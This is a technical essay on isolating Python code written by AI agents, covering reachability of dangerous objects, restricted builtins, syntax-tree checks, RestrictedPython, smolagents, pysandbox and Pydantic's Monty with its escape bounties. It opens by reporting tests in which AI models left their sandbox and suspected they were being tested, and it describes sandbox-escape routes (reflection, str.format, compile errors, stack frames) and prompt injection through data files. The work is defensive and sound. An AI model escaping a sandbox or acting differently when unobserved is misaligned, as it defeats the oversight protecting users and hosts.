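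Instructions reduced how often models left the sandbox. When the researchers described the sandbox and its rules, the newest models went outside it in about 2% of scenarios or fewer, although Mythos 5 still did so in nearly a quarter. The rules required a model to stop and say so if it needed access it didn't have. Giving models a tool for reporting holes in the sandbox also helped, so a REPL that blocks something should offer a way to request it.

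Credentials should stay out of reach of even the newest models, although these have improved a great deal. Anthropic designed the scenarios to tempt the models, so the rates don't measure how often this happens in everyday use. The newest models also suspected a test in 43% to 67% of Siren scenarios, and might be less careful when they don't suspect one. Even a rate of 3.1% means more than 50 cases in 1,800 scenarios, and an attacker would need only one. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) notes that Anthropic's own documentation says a model's behaviour is not a security control.

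The defaults below therefore assume that code will use whatever it can reach.

| Resource | Default | Narrowest useful grant | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading files | No file functions; the host supplies text | One named document, through a function that takes no path | Everything in that document |
| Changing files | No writing or deleting | A copy-on-write mount, with a person reviewing changes before the host saves them | All the originals in the mount, and any harmful change the reviewer misses |
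| Network | No connections or name lookups | A host function for one purpose, with the address fixed in the host | Whatever the code can put in the arguments, and any instructions hidden in the reply |
| Other programs | None | A host function that runs one fixed command in its own operating-system sandbox | Everything inside that sandbox |
| Secrets | An empty environment and no credential files | A host function that uses the secret, or a limited token for one session | Every action that the function or token allows |

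## Imports and reflection in ordinary Python

A REPL can follow every default in that table and still expose files, networks and secrets if the agent's code runs in an ordinary Python process. Removing `open` from the namespace removes only the name. The function stays in memory, along with everything else the process has loaded, and code may be able to recover the function by importing a module or using reflection.

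When code imports a module, it receives an object whose attributes include functions, classes and, very often, other modules that the imported module uses internally. Hugging Face gives the example of `random`, which holds a reference to `os`, the module for handling files and starting programs. A developer who permits `random` may therefore also give the code access to `os`.

Reflection starts from values that the code already has. This harmless snippet defines a function and then looks inside it:

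```python
def add_tax(price):
    return price * tax_rate

print(type(add_tax))                # <class 'function'>
print(add_tax.__code__.co_names)    # ('tax_rate',)
```

The last line reads the function's compiled form, which shows that the function uses a variable called `tax_rate`. `__code__` is a dunder attribute, meaning its name begins and ends with two underscores. Debuggers and testing tools need attributes like this, but the same attributes connect almost everything in a Python process. Every value has a class, classes refer to other classes, and a function written in Python keeps a reference to all the global names in its module. A host function placed directly in the namespace can therefore let code reach the rest of the host's module.

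Python Wiki's *Sandboxed Python* describes an early case in which a program was given only one open file. In the Python of that time, the program could look up the file's type and use that type to open any other file.

### The reachability condition

How far code can get depends on what it has at the start and which steps it can take from there. Let N be the set of starting values. It contains everything in the namespace, and also everything that code can write out for itself, such as numbers, strings, lists and new functions. Let R be the smallest set that contains N and everything that these steps lead to:

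- Attribute access: if *x* is in R, so is every attribute *x.a*.
- Indexing: if *x* and *k* are in R, so is *x*[*k*].
- Calls: if *f* and its arguments are in R, so is the value that the call returns, or the exception that it raises.

Finally, let D be the set of dangerous objects, meaning those that give code access to the host that the developer did not grant. The unrestricted `open` function is one example, and a database connection with the host's password is another. The sandbox holds only if R and D have nothing in common:

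R ∩ D = ∅

A whitelist of names determines N but not R. If a namespace contains only `print`, `len` and a string holding a contract, the string alone has about 80 attributes, each of which is an object with attributes of its own. R isn't empty even when the namespace is, because code can still write `"hello"`, and that string has a class.

The condition is necessary but not sufficient. A memory bug in the interpreter might give code an object outside R, and an infinite loop can stall the host without using any dangerous object. An assignment that alters a shared object may also change what a later step returns.

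No general procedure can compute R, because a call can run any program. A developer can instead try to show that no single step leads to anything dangerous. untrustedpython's *Untrusted interpreters*, part of the documentation for a security package used with the Zope web framework, gives such a rule. Code may reach outside its environment only by calling functions wrapped in security proxies, and every attribute access must return a proxy or a basic object. If the starting values and the results of every step are all proxies or basic objects, then so is everything in R.

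This argument works only if code can't use basic objects to reach anything outside the whitelist. In ordinary Python, code can do this through the dunder attributes of numbers and strings, so the sandbox also has to block those attributes.

### Running code with fewer built-in functions

The simplest method is to shrink N. Python keeps functions such as `open` and `print` in a table of built-ins, and the host can supply a smaller table:

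```python
namespace = {"__builtins__": {"print": print, "len": len}}

exec('print(len("contract"))', namespace)   # prints 8
exec('open("notes.txt")', namespace)        # NameError: name 'open' is not defined
```

When a snippet uses a name, Python looks for it in the namespace and then in the table of built-ins, and raises an error if it is in neither. An `import` statement calls the built-in function `__import__`, so imports also fail if the host leaves that function out of the table.

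In *LocalREPL*, the default mode of the recursive-language-model library, the host creates the reduced table, adds `context`, `llm_query` and a few other names, and passes each snippet to `exec`. The table leaves out `eval`, `exec`, `compile`, `input`, `globals` and `locals`. But it keeps `open`, so N already contains a dangerous object and the reachability condition fails before any snippet runs.

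Removing `open` would help only a little. A smaller table of builtins gives code fewer objects to start from, but the code can still reach everything the remaining objects lead to. `print`, `len` and every string are still live objects in the host's interpreter.

### Checking the syntax tree

Another method is to reject a snippet before it runs if it contains certain steps. Python's parser turns source code into a syntax tree, in which each node represents one element of the program, such as an import, a loop or an attribute access. A simple check might look like this:

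```python
import ast

ALLOWED_MODULES = {"json", "math"}

def check(source: str) -> ast.Module:
    tree = ast.parse(source)
    for node in ast.walk(tree):
        if isinstance(node, ast.ImportFrom):
            raise ValueError("use a plain import")
        if isinstance(node, ast.Import):
            for module in node.names:
                if module.name not in ALLOWED_MODULES:
                    raise ValueError(f"{module.name} is not available")
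        if isinstance(node, ast.Attribute) and node.attr.startswith("_"):
            raise ValueError("names starting with _ are not available")
    return tree
```

The check rejects statements such as `from math import sqrt` because they read an attribute of a module without producing an attribute node. Other Python syntax, including the pattern matching added in version 3.10, does the same, so this sketch is incomplete. A safer check lists the node types it accepts and rejects all others, including any that future versions of Python might add.

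*STELP* (2026), a system for running code from language models, uses such a whitelist. Its configuration for safety tests accepts about 30 kinds of node, including function definitions, loops, comprehensions and attribute access. It separately blocks calls to `exec` and `eval`. In one test case, the code put an import statement in a string and ran the string, so the module's name was unknown until run time. STELP blocked this code, while CodeShield, a scanner for insecure code, let it through.

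STELP also turns each refusal into feedback for the model. In one example, it blocked a call to a dunder method, and Llama 3.3 70B then rewrote the code to keep the same logic without the call.

*MoMHa* (2026), a system that optimizes the programs wrapped around language models, mostly uses denylists. It bans more than 16 modules, 13 functions including `open` and `getattr`, and eight attribute names such as `system` and `popen`, none of which are dunder attributes. If code obtained a dangerous function through reflection and renamed it, the check would not detect it.

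That problem also affects whitelists, because a syntax tree contains names, not the objects they will refer to at run time. A harmless-looking expression such as `report.tools` might use a permitted module, `report`, to reach another module, `tools`. Leading underscores are only a convention, and many libraries store their imports under ordinary names.

Large libraries make this worse. In *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026), a model writes code to set up small game-playing neural networks and may import 24 whitelisted modules. The system checks imports in the syntax tree and again as the code runs. Because the whitelist includes NumPy, a library for numerical computing, the developers also had to add a denylist of NumPy's functions for reading and writing files. The system blocks `getattr`, which looks up an attribute from a name given as text, but at least two whitelisted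 modules can do the same lookup.

This would be a serious gap if the code might be hostile. The developers assume that whoever writes the code is not adversarial but might accidentally read data it shouldn't. They also run the code in a separate process with an empty working folder and no secrets in its environment.

### Text that becomes code or attribute names

Functions such as `eval`, `exec` and `compile` defeat a syntax-tree check because they turn text into code after the check has finished. The tree contains only a string, which a snippet can assemble from pieces so that no forbidden word appears in the source. `getattr` takes an attribute name as a string, so a snippet can hide attribute names in the same way.

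MoMHa relaxes this rule for mathematical reasoning by permitting `eval` and `compile` so that programs can parse expressions. For those tasks, its bans apply only to code written out in the program, so they don't cover code in a string passed to `eval`. The system runs its programs with time limits and an almost empty environment, but these would not stop code from reading files. A host function that parses only arithmetic would meet the same need more safely.

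Compiling text can be dangerous even if the result never runs. *The pysandbox project is broken* (Stinner, 2013) describes such a flaw in pysandbox, Stinner's own Python sandbox. The `compile` function's error messages quoted the offending line of a file, so code could use them to read any file on the disk one line at a time.

Text formatting is easier to overlook. Python's `format` method fills in a template, and the template can name attributes:

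```python
template = "Total: {order.total} euros"
print(template.format(order=order))
```

Here `format` reads the `total` attribute of `order`, but the syntax tree contains no node for this lookup because the template is just a string. A template supplied by untrusted code can chain such lookups from one object to the next and print the results. Launchpad's *CVE 2023-41039* describes this as possible critical disclosure of information, because the template can read every object reachable by attribute access and indexing from the ones supplied. Python's newer f-strings are less of a problem because the parser puts their expressions into the syntax tree, where a check can find them.

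A sandbox has to block `str.format`, `str.format_map` and `string.Formatter`, or replace them with versions that don't read attributes.

### Rewriting attribute access

RestrictedPython postpones part of the decision until the program runs. Developers of websites built with Zope have long used it to let people add small scripts through a browser. It replaces Python's `compile` function with one that changes how the program reads and writes objects. As RestrictedPython's *Policies & builtins* explains, the compiled program calls a guard function for each such step. The translation looks roughly like this:

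```python
# what the user writes
total = order.price + order.fees[0]

# what runs
total = _getattr_(order, "price") + _getitem_(_getattr_(order, "fees"), 0)
```

The host supplies the guards. Each receives the actual object as well as the attribute name or index, so it can allow `price` on an order and block the same name on anything else. A check of the source code cannot do this reliably, because the object that `order` refers to is known only at run time. The default attribute guard blocks the `format` method of strings and any name that begins with an underscore. Other guards control writing to objects, printing and imports.

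RestrictedPython provides tools for restricting code but leaves the policy to the developer. Its documentation warns that restricted compilation alone is not enough for a sandbox, because calls to libraries still work. The guards cover attribute access in the user's script, but a library function runs as ordinary Python and can read attributes that the guards would block, which is why text formatting caused problems.

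### Interpreting the tree one operation at a time

The local interpreter in smolagents parses the agent's code into a syntax tree and carries out each node itself, instead of passing the code to Python's own interpreter. To add two values, for example, it evaluates the left side, then the right side, then adds them. It can therefore refuse undefined operations and unlisted imports when it reaches them. It also stops a `while` loop after a million iterations.

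According to Hugging Face's *New smolagents update*, the developers later made the interpreter inspect every value that an evaluation returns and block dangerous modules and functions. In terms of the reachability condition, the interpreter controls the steps and also tests whether the result of each step is in D. This should catch a dangerous module stored under a harmless-looking name, which a check of the source would miss.

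But because the interpreter handles real Python objects, a permitted function runs without the interpreter's restrictions. The interpreter also checks results against a list of dangerous objects, so an object that isn't on the list passes even if it gives access to one that is. Monty avoids this problem by using its own objects.

### DrugClaw and SeqMaestro

Two research systems of 2026 combine several of these methods. DrugClaw, the medicines agent mentioned earlier, has 57 "skills", each a Python class that looks up records in a source such as the labels of approved drugs. The developers wanted code to use the particular filters that each skill offers, but thought it unsafe to run arbitrary Python. As *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* explains, a lookup goes through these steps:

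1. A model writes a short program for one skill.
2. The host parses the program and rejects it if it contains any of nine node types. These cover `while` loops, `with` blocks, class definitions, `lambda` functions, `global` and `nonlocal` declarations, and three kinds of asynchronous code.
3. The host rejects any import other than `json`, `math`, `re` and `statistics`.
4. The program runs with 24 built-ins, such as `len`, `sorted`, `str` and `print`. `open`, `eval` and `getattr` are not among them.
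5. The program receives the skill through a proxy that refuses dunder attributes.
6. A timer stops the program if it takes too long.

If the program fails at any point, the host logs the failure without telling the user and calls the skill's ordinary search function with the original question. This fallback allows the rules to be strict, because wrongly rejecting a program loses some precision but not the whole answer. The validator rejected fewer than 1% of programs, and the timer stopped fewer than 0.5% of skill calls.

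Each rule removes something useful to an attacker, but the published design has gaps. It lists a dunder check for the proxy but none for strings or the four modules, which are also live Python objects. It also lists no step for wrapping what the proxy returns, which Zope's rule requires. A Python method keeps a reference to the object it belongs to, so an unwrapped method could expose the object behind the proxy. The low rejection rate comes from ordinary use, so it is weak evidence of how well the rules would stop a hostile program.

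SeqMaestro searches DNA and RNA sequences for patterns that predict a biological outcome. A language model proposes features to measure, and writes each one as a small Python function. Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues (2026), in *SeqMaestro*, point out that the model's prompt contains rows of the user's data, so a malicious data file could lead the model to write malicious code. Generated code therefore passes three checks:

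1. The host inspects the syntax tree. Imports must come from a short list, attribute names may not begin with two underscores, and the code may not refer to `open`, `eval`, `exec`, `compile` or `getattr`. Only imports and function definitions may appear at the top level, so loading a file of features does not by itself run the functions.
2. The code runs with a minimal set of built-ins and a restricted import mechanism.
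3. The host compiles the syntax tree that it inspected and never parses the text again.

The last measure closes a gap like the one between checking a file path and opening the file. If a host checks one copy of the source and runs another, a difference in how it stores, decodes or parses the text might let unchecked code run. The function `check` in the earlier sketch returns its tree so that the host can pass it directly to Python's compiler.

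SeqMaestro discards any function that fails and counts the failures, so the number of candidates visibly shrinks if a prompt starts producing unusable code.

Saveliev and colleagues write that the checks make accidental or casual misuse difficult, but that only process isolation, which they have not built, would stop a patient adversary. Isolation should be fairly easy to add here. A feature function takes a sequence of letters and usually returns a number or a true-or-false value, so a text-only boundary would lose almost nothing.

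Another part of the system has a larger security gap. For the published results, an agent with shell and file system access ran the whole analysis and wrote its own code when it encountered an unfamiliar file format. A malicious data file might influence that agent too, and its code would not pass through the three checks.

### Python's own attempts and pysandbox

Early versions of Python included two modules for restricted execution, `rexec` and `Bastion`. According to the Python Wiki, both had known bugs, and a redesign of Python's classes made the problems worse. The developers withdrew the modules in Python 2.3 to avoid giving a false sense of security.

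Pysandbox shows how such a project can fail. A developer called Tav had written a sandbox that hid sensitive attributes, and challenged Python's core developers to break it. They quickly did, but Stinner thought the idea was promising, added more protections, and released pysandbox 1.0 in June 2010. It used a whitelist for built-in functions and a denylist for object attributes (Stinner, 2011, *Python jails*). In *Add a frozendict builtin type*, Stinner (2012) acknowledged that any omission from a denylist would be a vulnerability.

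The sandbox's restrictions had several omissions. Three months after the first release, someone found that code could alter the table of built-ins and so replace the sandbox's own functions. Stinner blocked the usual ways of deleting dictionary entries, then had to block another way of changing the same dictionary. More flaws followed seven months later. Participants in a 2013 security challenge found two vulnerabilities in less than a day. One was the file-reading flaw in `compile`. The other let code go from an error's traceback to the records of functions still running in the trusted part of the program, and from there to the program's global names.

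Stinner fixed both and then abandoned the design for two reasons. The first was that nobody could review all the code the sandbox depended on. Any bug in CPython, the standard Python interpreter, might allow an escape, and its two main directories held more than 126,000 lines of C. Even giving code access only to strings exposes about 20,000 lines, according to a later estimate by Stinner that D'Aprano (2016) quotes in *Challenge*.

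The second reason was that the protections made Python hard to use. Code in pysandbox could not delete an entry from a dictionary, and developers could not pass arbitrary objects into it. Stinner thought pysandbox was impractical for anything much more complex than arithmetic, and turning off any one protection would have made it unsafe. The project's code page, vstinner's *pysandbox*, now recommends running Python inside a sandbox instead of putting a sandbox inside Python.

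Restricting Python this heavily is less of a problem when only text crosses the boundary. An agent that splits, searches and summarises a contract needs few of the features that pysandbox removed and none of the host's objects. This weakens Stinner's second reason but not his first.

### RestrictedPython's advisories

RestrictedPython has lasted much longer, and its developers continue to maintain it. Public databases list at least six flaws from 2023 to 2026:

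- In 2023, code could reach stack frames, which are Python's records of running functions. Vulners' *RestrictedPython vulnerable to arbitrary code execution via stack frame sandbox escape* explains that generators, a permitted feature, gave access to them. Versions 5.3 and 6.1 fixed this.
- Later that year came the flaw in text formatting described above. Versions 5.4 and 6.2 fixed it.
- Tenable's *CVE-2024-47532* (2024) describes a leak through an attribute of an error object together with the `string` module. Version 7.3 fixed it.
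- Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-22153* (2025) describes a bug in CPython itself, in a new form of error handling written `except*`. Some Python versions confused one type of object with another, which let code bypass the restrictions. The flaw has a severity of 7.9 out of 10, and RestrictedPython 8.0 responded by removing support for the feature.
- INCIBE's *CVE-2026-55830* (2026) describes a way for code to replace a guard function with a parameter of the same name. RestrictedPython had checked the names of most kinds of parameter but had missed one. The severity is 8.3, and version 8.3 fixed it.
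- GCVE's *Restrictedpython* added an escape through the formatter in the `string` module in October 2026.

Half of these involve Python's tools for formatting or handling strings, and came years after the developers had learned that those tools were dangerous. Two others involve syntax that Python added long after RestrictedPython was created. A filter can therefore become unsafe when the language gains new features, even if the filter's own code hasn't changed.

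The practical effect of a flaw depends on the program around the filter. GitLab, which runs its own database of advisories, says that code that replaced the guards could always bypass the host's access policy. It could also run arbitrary code if the host handled objects from the sandbox unsafely, for example by loading them with pickle.

GitLab notes that the stack-frame flaw endangered only sites where untrusted people could write scripts, which it calls "likely to be extremely rare" for Zope. This situation is common with agents, because untrusted people can use prompt injection to influence the code an agent writes.

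### The two main flaws in smolagents

The record of smolagents is shorter, but it includes one flaw involving imports and one involving reflection. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-5120* (2025), the import flaw let code use approved modules and functions to run arbitrary code in the host, despite checks before and during execution. Version 1.17.0 fixed it.

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-542* (2026) rates the severity of this flaw 9.9 out of 10, GitLab rates it 10, and OSV's *CVE-2025-5120* (2025) rates it 7.6. The 9.9 score is based on the assumptions that an attack requires no user action and that damage can spread beyond the flawed program. The 7.6 score is based on the opposite assumptions. The 9.9 score seems more accurate for an agent that browses the web unattended and runs its code in the host.

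CVE-2025-9959, the dunder-attribute flaw mentioned earlier, concerned reflection. It has a severity of 7.6, and OSV lists version 1.21.0 as the fix, but the fix turned out to be incomplete. In March 2026, *CVE-2026-4963* in NVD, the US government's database of flaws, reported gaps in the parts of the interpreter that handle function calls, `with` blocks and assignments such as `x += 1`. This second flaw has a severity of 5.3, and according to the entry, Hugging Face did not respond to an early report. Snyk's *smolagents@1.26.0* still lists a code-injection flaw in the local interpreter of that later version.

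An interpreter of this kind needs a check in every piece of code that handles an operation. If one piece lacks the check, a program can use that operation to take a forbidden step.

Hugging Face's *Python code executors* for version 1.25.0 called the local interpreter "suitable for running untrusted code". In the version 1.26.0 documentation, Hugging Face replaced that phrase with a warning that the interpreter "is not a security sandbox" and told developers to run untrusted code in a remote executor.

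### Is a filter worth having?

Critics of these filters think developers should put their effort elsewhere. In *The pysandbox project is broken*, a reply to Stinner's message, Coghlan (2013) trusted only platform-level isolation, such as Linux containers, and even that only slightly. Coghlan added that Lua, a much smaller language than Python, is also hard to secure inside a host process.

The people who maintain filters mostly accept this. RestrictedPython's documentation says that it is neither a sandbox system nor a secured environment. Hugging Face's new warning says the same about its local interpreter. *SPEAR*, whose whitelist includes the data libraries pandas and NumPy, assumes a trusted model working on a company's own data, and recommends a machine without network access if the data is sensitive. The maintainers argue that a filter stops accidents and easy misuse, and that isolation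 should back it up.

*Challenge* (Stinner, 2010) quotes a message saying that the Python sandbox shows users what they can and can't do, while the operating system provides the real security. This suits an agent, which can read an error message and try something else. If a model in an isolated process tries to open a file, a filter lets it learn immediately that files are unavailable. Without the filter, the model may get a confusing failure, or may open a useless file and draw the wrong conclusion from it.

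The remaining disagreement is about what happens when a developer installs only the filter. According to the smolagents 1.13.0 documentation, code ran locally by default, and isolating it took extra work. Developers can also weaken a filter without noticing, for example by adding modules to the smolagents import list, which NCC Group advises against.

Hugging Face reported in the same documentation that it had used the local interpreter for various tasks without seeing damage. This is reasonable evidence about accidents but weak evidence about attacks, because Hugging Face doesn't report that anyone was trying to break out during those tasks. People who did try to break pysandbox, RestrictedPython and smolagents succeeded in each case.

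Isolation also makes the reachability condition much easier to meet. A filter is meant to keep R small while the host's files, credentials and connections remain in the same process. If the developer moves the REPL to a process that has none of these and cannot obtain them, D is nearly empty. Code that gets past the filter can then inspect the whole interpreter but will find little of value.

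## Interpreters built without host access

The methods in the previous section all start with an interpreter that can reach the host, then try to block that access. A developer can instead write a new interpreter that has no file or network functions and cannot use the host's modules. Pydantic took this approach with Monty, released in early 2026. Monty runs a subset of Python and contains none of CPython's C code.

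Monty's interpreter contains no code that opens a file. When a snippet calls `open`, the interpreter stops and passes a description of the file operation to the host, where a separate component handles it. If the host has granted no file access, the call fails.

Pydantic lists two exceptions to this rule. By default, code can read the clock, and the operating system seeds its random number generator. Pydantic calls the clock a weak capability because code can time operations and might learn a little about data it cannot read. A host can give the session a fixed time instead, which also makes runs easier to repeat.

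### From a snippet to a paused call

Suppose an agent has to convert 250 dollars into euros, and the host offers the `exchange_rate` function described earlier. The model writes two lines:

```python
rate = exchange_rate("EUR")
round(250 * rate, 2)
```

Monty handles them as follows:

1. It parses the source with the parser from Ruff, a tool for checking Python code. If the snippet uses a feature that Monty doesn't support, it fails here, before any line has run.
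2. If the developer has turned on type checking, a checker called ty compares the snippet with declarations of the host functions, such as `def exchange_rate(currency: str) -> float`. The call `exchange_rate(978)` would fail at this point because 978 is not a string.
3. Monty compiles the snippet into bytecode, a series of simple instructions for its own virtual machine.
4. The virtual machine runs the instructions until it reaches the call to `exchange_rate`. It has no function of that name, so it pauses and passes the name and the argument to the host.
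5. The host decides what to do. It can run the real function, return an error or wait for a person to approve the call.
6. The host sends back a result, and the virtual machine continues as though an ordinary function had returned it.

Most developers let the library answer these calls from a table of host functions. A host can also answer each one itself, as in this example, adapted from the package page for version 1.7.0 by Pydantic (2026):

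```python
from pydantic_monty import Monty

code = 'rate = exchange_rate("EUR")\nround(250 * rate, 2)'

with Monty() as pool:
    with pool.checkout() as session:
        paused = session.feed_start(code)
        print(paused.function_name, paused.args)      # exchange_rate ('EUR',)
        done = paused.resume({"return_value": 0.92})
        print(done.output)                            # 230.0
```

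The sandboxed code never holds the real `exchange_rate` function. It has only a name and, later, a number.

This protection doesn't require type checking, but type checking catches mistakes before a script runs. If a script sends four emails and then calls another function with the wrong type of argument, the check rejects it before the first email is sent.

Imports work similarly. The host can supply a table of modules, and Monty never uses the host's import system. If a module is neither built into Monty nor in the table, Monty may look for a file of that name among the files the session can already read and run it as sandboxed code with the same restrictions.

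The host can also offer an object through a wrapper that lists what code may use. In Pydantic's example, the wrapper around a bank account lets code read `owner` and `balance` and call `withdraw`, but not `close`. A wrapper allows nothing by default. If a permitted method returns another object, the call fails unless the developer has written a rule for wrapping that object too. This satisfies the Zope rule that every step must return a proxy or a basic value.

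The wrapper limits which methods the code can call but does not make those methods safe. In the bank account example, `withdraw` subtracts whatever number it receives, so code could raise the balance by withdrawing a negative amount.

### Saving a paused session

While Monty waits for the host, the interpreter holds the whole session as data: the variables, the bytecode and the current point of execution. It holds no network connections, because the host makes those. The host can therefore save the session as a string of bytes and load it later, even on a different machine.

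This is useful when a person has to approve a call. Suppose an agent's script calls `place_order` on a Friday evening. The host can save the paused session and shut the process down:

```python
saved = paused.dump()                        # store these bytes

# on Monday, in a new session
paused = new_session.load_snapshot(saved)
paused.resume({"return_value": "order placed"})
```

The script then continues from the line where it stopped, with its variables intact. Without snapshots, the host would have to keep the process running all weekend or restart the script and repeat any earlier calls.

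Pydantic says that nobody can save a CPython process this way, and that a snapshot of a small virtual machine takes gigabytes, while a Monty snapshot takes a few kilobytes. A Monty snapshot would presumably be larger if the session had read a long contract into a variable.

The host has to protect saved sessions from tampering. A snapshot includes the session's resource limits and can request calls to host functions, so someone who altered the bytes might loosen the limits or trigger calls that the model's code never made. Pydantic warns that Monty does not check where a snapshot came from, and recommends trusted storage or a cryptographic signature. A plain checksum isn't enough, because an attacker who changes the bytes can recalculate it.

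A genuine snapshot contains whatever the code had read, so the host should store it as securely as the original documents. Loading it twice runs the rest of the script twice, so a host that doesn't track used snapshots might place the same order again.

### What version 1 supports

Pydantic released Monty 1.7.0 on 24 November 2026 and classifies it as stable. According to Pydantic's *Limitations*, Monty is meant to match CPython 3.14 in everything it implements, and the documentation lists every known difference.

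The current version supports:

- functions, closures, comprehensions, and decorators on functions and classes
- simple classes, including ones that inherit from other classes written in Python
- loops, `match` statements, `with` blocks and ordinary error handling
- `async` and `await`, so that a script can wait for several host functions at once
- f-strings, `str.format`, `eval` and `exec`
- parts of 32 standard modules, among them `json`, `re`, `math`, `datetime`, `csv` and `statistics`.

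It omits:

- third-party packages, including NumPy and pandas
- generator functions, which use `yield`
- `del`, for variables and for dictionary entries
- class methods, static methods and properties
- new types of exception
- `socket`, `subprocess`, `threading`, `multiprocessing` and `ctypes`, which Pydantic leaves out because they would breach the sandbox
- `enum`, `logging`, `string`, `urllib` and other modules that Pydantic has not implemented.

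Monty supports some features that have caused problems for Python filters, but it restricts what they can reach. Code that a snippet passes to `eval` or `exec` runs in the same virtual machine as the snippet, under the same limits, and can call only the same host functions. `str.format` can read attributes, but only those of Monty's own objects or of objects the host has chosen to share.

A model can cope with many of the omissions by rewriting its code. The programmer Simon Willison tried an early version of Monty that didn't support classes. In *Running Pydantic’s Monty Rust sandboxed Python subset in WebAssembly*, Willison (2026) argued that this hardly matters for an agent, because language models are good at reading an error message and trying another approach. In May, he had Anthropic's Claude Code examine a newer release. Unsupported features generally failed with clear errors and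 did not reach the host (Willison, 2026, *pydantic-monty investigation*).

Differences that produce no error are more troublesome. In ordinary Python, a class can define a `__bool__` method to decide whether its objects count as true or false. Monty ignores this method and treats every such object as true, so an `if` statement may take the wrong branch. By default, a call to `time.sleep(60)` returns after ten seconds. Neither case produces an error or warning for the model to react to, so the developer should mention these differences in the agent's instructions if they are likely to matter.

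### How quickly it starts

In early 2026, Pydantic reported that Monty started in 0.004 ms, compared with 195 ms for Docker, a widely used container system, and 2,800 ms for Pyodide, a version of CPython that runs in web browsers. Monty ran inside the host's own process at that time. It now runs in a separate worker process by default, and Pydantic has published newer figures:

| Sandbox | Start-up, early 2026 | New sandbox, newer test | Ten commands, newer test |
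|---|---|---|---|
| Monty | 0.004 ms | 0.80 ms | 0.40 ms |
| Python in Wasmtime, a WebAssembly runtime | not tested | 16 ms | 180 ms |
| Docker on the same machine | 195 ms | 195 ms | 700 ms |
| Online sandbox service | about 1,000 ms or more | 1,500 ms | 400 ms |
| Pyodide | 2,800 ms | 2,700 ms | 35 ms |

Pydantic made all of these measurements itself, and the newer test favours Monty in two ways. Monty used a worker from a pool the application had already created, while the other sandboxes started from scratch. Monty also kept its variables between commands. The others had no persistent interpreter in this test, so they reran all the earlier commands for each new one, for a total of 55 commands instead of ten. A developer could avoid much of this delay by starting containers in advance and keeping a Python REPL open in each.

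Monty would probably still be faster, but the difference matters less to a single agent than it might seem from the table. In one of Pydantic's examples, an agent compared the weather in two cities with one script and two model calls, which took 9.1 seconds in total. Waiting 195 ms for Docker to start would have added about 2%. Start-up time matters more for a service that runs thousands of short scripts for different users and creates a fresh sandbox for each one.

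In the early test of Monty, a small script took about a thousand times as long with type checking as without it (4.8 ms versus 0.0045 ms), but 4.8 ms is still very short compared with a model call.

### The Hack Monty bounties

Pydantic tested Monty with Hack Monty, a competition to break out of it. The first round opened on 20 April 2026. Pydantic set up a public server that ran any Python code people sent to it, with Monty as the only sandbox. The server held one secret in a file and another in an environment variable, and Pydantic offered $5,000 for reading either through a flaw in Monty.

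The server received almost 1.5 million requests from about 650 addresses, and participants submitted 65 claims. Owen Kwan of the security company Veria Labs won the bounty in less than 48 hours by using a memory-safety flaw in the interpreter to run code on the server and read the environment variable. Pydantic fixed the flaw in version 0.0.16 and then reviewed the other parts of Monty where a similar one could occur.

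Several other participants mistakenly believed they had found the secret. The server gave code an imitation file system that was supposed to be separate for each request, but a mistake in the server's host code left files written in one request available in the next. Someone wrote a file at the path where the secret was supposed to be, and these participants then read it. Stanislav Fort of the security company AISLE received $300 for being the first to identify the weakness. Monty's creator, who had written the file-system component, said its interface was so bad that even its own author had misused it.

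Pydantic opened the second round at the end of May with a $10,000 prize, which it funded together with Hugging Face and Prefect, a software company that uses Monty in its own tools. The targets were the same. According to Pydantic's *Hack Monty Round 3 & Round 2 results*, nobody escaped or read either secret, and Pydantic paid no bounty. Participants did report crashes and code that got around a resource limit.

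The third round ran in August 2026, with a bounty of up to $20,000. Participants connected to a remote server that gave each connection its own Monty process. Pydantic's *Hack Monty* lists limits of 10 MiB of memory and five seconds of execution per session. The targets were broader than before and included reaching files outside a mounted folder, crashing the server, and seeing another participant's code or data.

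Pydantic does not seem to have announced a result. Its *Agent Sandboxes*, a product page from November 2026, says that the final round ran through August but not whether anyone escaped. Pydantic had planned to release version 1 after the round and has since done so. This suggests that the round turned up no flaw that Pydantic couldn't fix, though someone may still have won.

The first two rounds are useful evidence because people had months and a financial reason to try to break Monty. The first round also shows that a large number of requests proves little by itself. Before the competition, Pydantic believed Monty was hard to escape, but a skilled researcher escaped in less than two days. The second round had a larger prize and a corrected interpreter, but Pydantic doesn't report how many people took part.

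Monty has also changed a lot since these tests. Pydantic's *The Python Subset* lists 13 standard modules for the August 2026 version, which had no `match` statements, class inheritance, `eval`, `exec` or `str.format`. The November version has all of these and 32 modules. Much of its code was therefore written after the competition. Pydantic still pays for reports of escapes, but a permanent offer may attract less attention than an event with a deadline.

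### Reflection and interpreter bugs

Monty's design largely prevents code from using reflection to escape. The expression `add_tax.__code__`, used in an earlier example to inspect a function's compiled form, raises an error in Monty. According to Pydantic's *Python language / parser*, functions have only two dunder attributes, both for type annotations. Code also can't access the table of built-ins or the object that loads modules.

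Monty protects the host mainly by keeping objects such as the host's `open` function or a database connection out of the interpreter, rather than by blocking these attributes. If Pydantic added more of the attributes, code could explore Monty's own objects in greater detail, but it still couldn't find those host objects. In terms of the reachability condition, the only dangerous objects that code can reach by ordinary steps are ones the host has handed over.

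Many of the flaws in RestrictedPython and smolagents let code get from a harmless object to a real Python object that the filter was supposed to hide. Monty has no hidden host objects for code to reach this way.

Monty also avoids the problem that new Python syntax caused for RestrictedPython. It rejects `except*` when it parses the code, and will keep rejecting it until Pydantic adds support.

When an interpreter is built without host access, code can escape mainly through bugs in the interpreter. A memory bug can let code overwrite the interpreter's data and take control of its process. The code is then no longer limited to the listed host functions and can use any files and connections the operating system allows the process to use.

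Monty's developers chose Rust partly for this reason. Rust's compiler rejects most programs that could misuse memory, but a programmer can mark a section as `unsafe` and take responsibility for it. Monty has few of these sections, so they are much easier to review than the 126,000 lines of C that worried Stinner. However, a mistake elsewhere in the program can still make an `unsafe` section misbehave.

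CPython has had decades of use, while Monty has been public for less than a year. Pydantic acknowledged this in its first announcement, writing that "real hardness comes with time and stress".

An escape is most serious when Monty runs inside the host's process, as it did at first. Prefect said it sponsored the second bounty because any escape from an embedded sandbox compromises the host. Developers who use Monty from Rust can still run it this way. Pydantic's *monty 0.0.21*, the documentation of an earlier Rust version, presents this as an advantage because it avoids the cost and delay of a container. For an agent that reads text from strangers, a container's delay is usually worth accepting.

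### Python compiled to WebAssembly

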